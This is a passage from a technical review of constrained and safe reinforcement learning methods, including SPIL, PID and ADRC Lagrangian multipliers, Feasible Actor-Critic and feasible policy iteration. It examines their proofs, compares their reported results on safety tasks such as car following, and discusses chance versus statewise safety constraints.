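Peng and colleagues argue that the proportional term makes this last condition more likely to hold, because they wrongly take ∇p∇pᵀ to be "always positive definite". The term adds friction of K_P (∇p·u)² along a direction u, which is zero whenever u is at right angles to ∇p. The matrix has rank one, so it adds friction in only one direction, while the car's policy network has about 4,500 weights. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, which had derived the same term two years earlier, correctly calls the matrix positive semi-definite.

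That single direction is useful, though, because it changes the safe probability fastest. At a well-behaved optimum, the curvature already provides friction along the directions that leave the safe probability unchanged. By a standard result in optimisation, a large enough K_P then makes M positive definite, so the argument for adding a proportional term still holds despite the mistake.

The neural networks in the experiments are not well-behaved in this sense, so the theorem's assumption fails for them. They use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every action of the policy unchanged. Reward and safe probability therefore don't change in that direction, and at the optimum M has no friction there, whatever the value of K_P. This is probably harmless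 in practice, since drifting in such a direction doesn't change the policy, but a correct theorem would have to allow for it.

The paper also has a sign error. It defines p as p_s + 1 − δ, which could only be zero if the safe probability were negative. With a positive multiplier, the equations work if p is the violation, 1 − δ − p_s. Under that definition, however, the condition p ≥ 0, which the paper uses to extend the theorem to the real, inequality-constrained problem, would require an unsafe policy. The error also affects the paper's advice that a convex safe probability helps convergence, because under the corrected equations it should be concave. A quantity that stays between 0 and 1 cannot be strictly convex or strictly concave over the whole space of weights, so the paper is also wrong to suggest that the property could hold everywhere.

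The algorithm analyzed in the proof differs from SPIL in two further ways. The proof omits the factor 1/(1+λ) from the policy update, which should matter little near the optimum, where λ barely changes. It also handles the inequality by adding a variable that changes along with the weights, whereas SPIL instead keeps the sum and the multiplier from falling below zero.

The proof treats training as continuous, which also hides the main danger of a large K_P. In the equations above, increasing K_P only adds damping. Real training moves in finite steps, so a strong reaction to a small violation can carry the policy well past the limit before the next correction. In the group's simulations, the penalty method oscillated at K_P = 80, and SPIL's results were most erratic at K_P = 60. The theorem helps explain why some proportional feedback steadies training, but it doesn't show how much to use.

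### Outside tests of PI and PID multipliers

Other groups have tested multipliers with proportional and integral terms, though with limits on average cost instead of probability. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) compared a PID multiplier with a plain Lagrangian one on a simulated robot arm and two navigation tasks. Training was somewhat more stable with PID, but there was no significant difference in performance even after considerable tuning.

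Their figures for one navigation task show why better control of the multiplier may not be enough. The cost limit was 20 per episode, and both methods met it on average, at 18.2 with PID and 19.2 without. Yet under each method, at least a tenth of episodes had a cost of 52 or more. The average is therefore a poor measure of safety, even when a PID controller holds it at the limit. SPIL avoids this particular problem by controlling the probability of a breach directly.

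PID does better in a more recent comparison. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three multiplier rules with four standard learning algorithms on two simulated tasks. Their own rule uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the combined effect of noise and policy changes and cancels it. The table gives the percentage of training in which each method violated the cost limit.

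| Algorithm | CarPush, plain | CarPush, PID | CarPush, ADRC | RacecarGoal, plain | RacecarGoal, PID | RacecarGoal, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

PID beat the plain multiplier in seven of the eight comparisons, but several of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The policy also violated the constraint for 45% to 73% of training with PID. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PID's sensitivity to its settings, which vary from task to task. They were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune PID well, but Sootla and colleagues also had trouble with it.

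The ADRC method begins with a cost limit close to the untrained policy's actual cost and tightens it gradually, which avoids a huge initial error. SPIL's integral separation instead leaves large early errors out of the sum. When Zhang and colleagues removed the gradual limit from their PPO version on RacecarGoal, violations rose from 33% to 65% of training. A gradually rising safety requirement would be easy to add to SPIL and could be a good alternative to separation.

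Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object to all Lagrangian methods because these respond only after a violation. Their method adds a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. On a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 450, its cost averaged 432 ± 16, compared with 515 ± 294 for a plain Lagrangian method. They did not test a PI or PID multiplier in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap one would have closed. Their objection partly applies to SPIL, because it has no derivative term to anticipate violations.

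No group outside the original team appears to have published a test of SPIL itself. The outside studies used model-free learning and left out integral separation, so they are evidence about only one of SPIL's components.

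## Choosing between a probability limit and safety from every state

SPIL limits the probability of a safety breach, averaged over the states in which the policy may start. The constraint therefore allows some risk of a breach, and that risk can exceed the limit from some starting states as long as the average does not. These are separate choices, and a designer may want a stricter version of one without the other.

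### What averaging permits

SPIL averages safety over starting states, so a policy that always fails from 10% of them and never from the rest counts the same as one that is 90% safe from every starting state.

Training can easily produce a policy that always fails from some starting states, because all states share one multiplier λ. Suppose that full safety reduces reward by 1 unit from nine in ten starting states and by 5 units from the tenth, and that the policy is otherwise certain to breach the constraint. For any λ between 1 and 5, a sufficiently flexible policy does best by staying safe from the easy states and breaching the constraint from the hard ones. This meets the requirement with the least loss of reward, but the hard states, such as a car cutting in just ahead, may matter most.

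Some episodes may start in states from which no policy can be safe. If 5% do, p_s cannot exceed 0.95. Under a 90% requirement, these episodes account for half of the permitted failures. Under a 99% requirement, the violation stays at 0.04 even when the policy is as safe as it can be, so SPIL's running sum keeps growing. With the car settings, 1,000 such iterations bring λ to about 25, which gives safety 96% of the weight even though more caution cannot help.

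An intermediate option keeps the probability but drops the averaging:

Pr[ h(s_t) < 0 for every t = 1, …, N | s_0 = s ] ≥ 1 − δ, for every feasible state s

A state is feasible here if at least one policy can stay safe from it with probability at least 1 − δ. A statewise method still allows failures, but it must meet this probability from every feasible starting state. This is hard to measure because only a few of SPIL's 4,096 rollouts per iteration start near any particular state, although together they give a good estimate of the average probability of staying safe. A statewise method therefore has to learn how this probability varies between states.

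If the required probability of safety is 1, averaging over starting states makes no difference, because the average can equal 1 only if the probability is 1 from every starting state, except those that have no chance of occurring.

### A multiplier for each state

Li's group took up the averaging problem in the same year as SPIL. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, illustrate it with emergency braking. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v, so at 20 m/s it needs 40 m. If an obstacle is 39 m ahead, no policy can avoid a crash, and the state is infeasible. At 41 m the state is feasible, but only a policy that brakes hard and early will be safe. (A figure caption in the paper has the inequality backwards, but the appendix has it right.)

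The group trained an ordinary Lagrangian policy on this task, using only feasible starting states and an averaged constraint, then ran it from a grid of 10,000 starting states. The region from which it avoided the obstacle did not match the true feasible region well.

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that computes a multiplier λ(s) for each state. Training raises λ(s) where the expected future cost is above its limit and lowers it where the cost is below. λ(s) falls to zero in states where the policy easily meets the limit, and settles at a positive value in states where the limit restricts the policy. In an infeasible state, the cost stays above the limit under every policy, so λ(s) grows without bound.

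A real network never outputs infinity, so Ma and colleagues treat a state as infeasible when λ(s) passes a threshold. They set it at 2 in their navigation tests, based on the relative sizes of the reward and cost gradients. In one episode, λ(s) passed the threshold near a moving block. The robot turned and waited until the block moved away, and λ(s) fell again. Passing the threshold could serve as a warning, but it is only approximate because the multiplier grows in proportion to the excess cost, so a barely infeasible state can look like a difficult feasible one for a long time.

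Each of FAC's multipliers is an integral controller and tends to oscillate, which SPIL was designed to reduce. Ma and colleagues cite SPIL but do not add a proportional term. They delay training the multiplier network until the expected cost is close to its limit, which has much the same purpose as integral separation. They still list oscillation among the method's unsolved problems.

FAC's constraint is also an expected cost and not a probability:

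E[ Σ γ_c^t c_t | s_0 = s ] ≤ d, for every feasible starting state s

Here c_t is the cost at step t, γ_c is its discount factor, and d is the limit. The constraint no longer averages over starting states, but it still averages over what happens afterwards, so a policy that meets it may do no harm in nine runs out of ten from a given state and a great deal in the tenth. The constraint would become a statewise chance constraint if the cost were the first-breach count of Cordiano and colleagues, with the count ending after N steps, γ_c = 1 and d = δ.

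### What FAC achieved

In two Safety Gym tasks, robots had to collect rewards while avoiding obstacles, and no more than 10% of their actions could be dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.99, this becomes a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 on the expected cost. The comparison methods all used averaged constraints. They were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which applies the cost limit within each policy update, and Lagrangian versions of the standard algorithms TRPO and PPO. An episode counted as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were dangerous.

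| Task | Method | Return | Dangerous actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | FAC | 17.08 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.67 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.76 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.48 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | FAC | 7.51 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.62 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.49 | 12.3% | 69 |
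| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.99 | 9.8% | 47 |

The clearest example of the weakness of averages is PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal, which met the limit on average even though 47 of its 100 test episodes were dangerous. FAC had far fewer dangerous episodes but earned the lowest return in both tasks.

The results do not show how much of the improvement comes from statewise multipliers. FAC's average rate was about 6%, well below the limit, and an ordinary method trained to an average of 6% would also have fewer dangerous episodes. FAC also builds on a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. The standard itself is loose, because a robot could take 100 dangerous actions in a 1,000-step episode and still count as safe.

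FAC had the highest average return in three tasks where simulated robots had to walk or run below a speed limit, and its average speeds stayed below the limit. In one of these tasks, its average return was only 1,318 to CPO's 1,303, a difference much smaller than the variation between CPO's runs.

### Can a stricter constraint earn more?

Ma and colleagues present two theorems in the same paper that conflict unless statewise training and training with an averaged constraint earn equal reward. The first is that statewise training earns at least as much reward as averaged training. The second is that, if every possible start is feasible, any policy that meets the cost limit from each start also meets it on average. The statewise method therefore chooses from a subset of the policies available to the averaged method, so its best policy cannot earn more reward than the averaged method's best.

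The error is in a lemma used by the proof in the appendix. The lemma states that if a function f(x, y) is convex in x and y together, its minimum over y is concave in x. The standard result is that this minimum is convex. For example, minimising x² + y² over y leaves x². The proof then applies Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to its value at the average point and has opposite directions for concave and convex functions. Correcting the lemma therefore reverses the inequality the proof relies on, and the proof fails.

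A statewise method can get more reward than an averaged one if some starting states are infeasible, because it drops the constraint there, while the averaged method has to make up for violations from those states by being safer from others. It may also get more reward because it trains better. Either could explain FAC's results in the speed tests. But if every starting state is feasible and training is perfect, requiring safety from each one cannot increase reward.

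### Methods that allow no breaches

Another paper from Li's group, *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), also requires certainty that the policy will stay within the limit at every future step, from every state where this is possible. It assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that a given state and action always lead to the same next state.

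Their method uses a function F(s) = γ^n, where n is the number of steps before the policy first breaches the constraint. If the breach is ten steps away and γ = 0.99, F is 0.90. If the policy never breaches the constraint, F is 0. Each iteration computes the current policy's reward and its feasible region, the set of states where F = 0. Inside that region, the method improves reward using only actions that keep the state inside it. Outside the region, it changes the policy only to delay the breach as long as possible. Because safety has strict priority over reward, the method has no multiplier to tune.

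Yang and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of states and exact calculations, the feasible region never shrinks from one iteration to the next and F converges to its best possible value. They note that PID multipliers, among which they include SPIL, give no such guarantee for the policies produced during training. But their own guarantee does not apply to the neural-network version, which treats a state as feasible when F is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, this means that the first breach is at least 230 steps away.

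In tests on cruise control, lane keeping, a pendulum and a quadrotor, the network version had no breaches from any starting state on a grid of feasible states. Its reward was 1% to 25% below a near-optimal controller's, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. A plain Lagrangian method also had no breaches on three of the four tasks, but it breached in 8.9% of quadrotor episodes. The reported percentages suggest that the grids had only about 15 to 24 starting states, so the tests could easily miss a small unsafe region. On harder robot navigation tasks, breaches were rare but still occurred.

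The cruise-control test is similar to SPIL's car-following task, but its front car drives at a constant speed, which removes the main source of risk in SPIL's version.

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Haitong Ma, Changliu Liu and colleagues, points out that a policy penalised only for actual breaches can lose what it learned about danger once it stops breaching, because it receives no more penalties. The paper's method instead learns a function that rises before a breach happens. The paper also argues that FAC's expected-cost constraint cannot deliver zero breaches.

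The group reports that the new method had no constraint violations in any test environment once training had converged. However, the method assumes deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't account for the unpredictable behaviour of other drivers. Tsinghua University lists a 2025 journal version, so the group was still pursuing this approach well after SPIL.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, draw on Li's 2023 textbook to distinguish training in a simulator from training on the real system. If the simulator is good, a policy can breach the limit there without harm, as SPIL's does. Training on the real system requires safe exploration, meaning that every policy tried during training must be safe.

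Their method starts with a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each action. It allows an action only if every state in the set is safe, however unlikely, and it shrinks the sets as it collects data. The method had no safety breaches in three simulated tasks, but its caution sometimes kept it from exploring. On a pendulum, it found only 52% of the safe state-action pairs, and 10% when the starting model was less certain. On a simpler task, it found all of them when given the correct bound on how sharply the dynamics can vary, but only 1% when the bound was 16% too high.

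*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports a similar trade-off, in which existing model-free methods can have difficulty becoming very safe without losing much task performance. Its method requires each policy update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the possible safety improvement, which leaves room to improve reward.

### When no state is certainly safe

Guaranteeing safety is often impossible when noise is unbounded. If the front car's speed can change by any amount in a single step, every gap has some chance of closing, so the feasible region is empty.

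Safety can be impossible to guarantee even when the noise is bounded. In SPIL's car model, the noise can slow the front car by up to 7 m/s², while the following car can brake at only 4 m/s². If both cars start at the same speed and the worst case happens at every step, the gap shrinks by 23.4 m over a 4 s rollout. To guarantee that the gap stays above 2 m for one rollout, a policy therefore needs a starting gap of more than 25.4 m. No starting gap is large enough to guarantee safety over an unlimited period, because in the model the front car can slow past zero and reverse.

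This worst case will never happen in practice, because it requires 40 noise values in a row that are each at least eight standard deviations from the average. A probability limit gives such sequences almost no weight, which is the best argument for SPIL's approach. A designer who wants certainty would first need a more realistic model, in which the front car stops instead of reversing. At 20 m/s, the same braking limits would then require a gap of about 23 m.

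### Risk over a whole drive

A probability limit covers a fixed period, and the chance of a breach can be much higher over a longer one. SPIL's car rollouts last 4 s, so an hour contains 900 such periods. If the policy is exactly 99.9% safe in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one breach in an hour is 1 − 0.999^900, or about 59%. A breach here means a gap of 2 m or less, not a crash.

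Limiting the chance of a breach in an hour to 1% would require each window to be safe with a probability of 99.9989%. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 270,000 rollouts without a breach, 66 times as many as SPIL runs in one iteration.

The calculation also assumes that every window begins from the same mix of states as in training. In a real drive, each window begins where the last one ended, so a policy that often drifts into states that were rare in training could be much less safe than its training average. Under a statewise chance constraint, each window would be at least 99.9% safe whatever happened before it, as long as every window ended in a feasible state. The 59% would then be an upper limit even if the windows were not independent.

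Ending in a feasible state is a separate requirement, which control engineers call recursive feasibility. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) likewise distinguishes states that are safe now from states that stay safe under a given policy. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 4 m/s² and has a stationary obstacle 51 m ahead. After 4 s of full braking, it is 3 m from the obstacle and still moving at 4 m/s. It has kept the 2 m minimum distance for the whole window, but it will breach that limit about 0.3 s later, even at full braking.

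Peng and colleagues rely on a long horizon to ensure recursive feasibility, but acknowledge in the journal paper that strict recursive feasibility "is hard to establish and still remains a major challenge". Their assumption that a long horizon is enough is more plausible for SPIL than for a controller that plans separately for each window. The actions of SPIL's policy depend only on the current state, so it cannot be reckless only in the last few steps. If it drives into dangerous states, some rollouts will probably reach them early enough for the breach to fall within the horizon. Still, the horizon should be longer than the time the car needs to stop. Braking at 4 m/s², a car takes 5 s to stop from 20 m/s, longer than SPIL's 4 s horizon.

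The network version of feasible policy iteration relies on a similar assumption over a longer but still finite horizon, since it treats a breach 230 steps away as no breach.

### What to ask before choosing

A designer should first decide how many breaches are acceptable over the whole period of use, such as a year of driving, and how serious each one would be. This determines the requirement for each window, which may differ between limits. An occasional gap of 1.9 m may be tolerable even though a collision is not, so it can make sense to put a chance constraint on the gap and a stricter statewise constraint on collisions.

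Requiring guaranteed safety makes sense only if the designer can justify a bound on the disturbances. That may be possible for a machine in a closed cell. For a car among human drivers, the designer has to assume limits on how the drivers behave, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption. If the bound is so wide that it leaves the policy almost no allowed actions, a statewise chance constraint is the better choice.

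The designer also needs to know which starting states will occur in use, and whether any of them are infeasible. SPIL is a reasonable choice if the training starting states are representative, the policy trains in simulation, and it does not matter which starting states lead to failure. The final test should still report safety separately for each kind of starting state. If 100,000 test rollouts are divided evenly among 100 groups of starting states, each group has 1,000, which is plenty to expose a group that always fails but too few to confirm 99.9% safety in each group.
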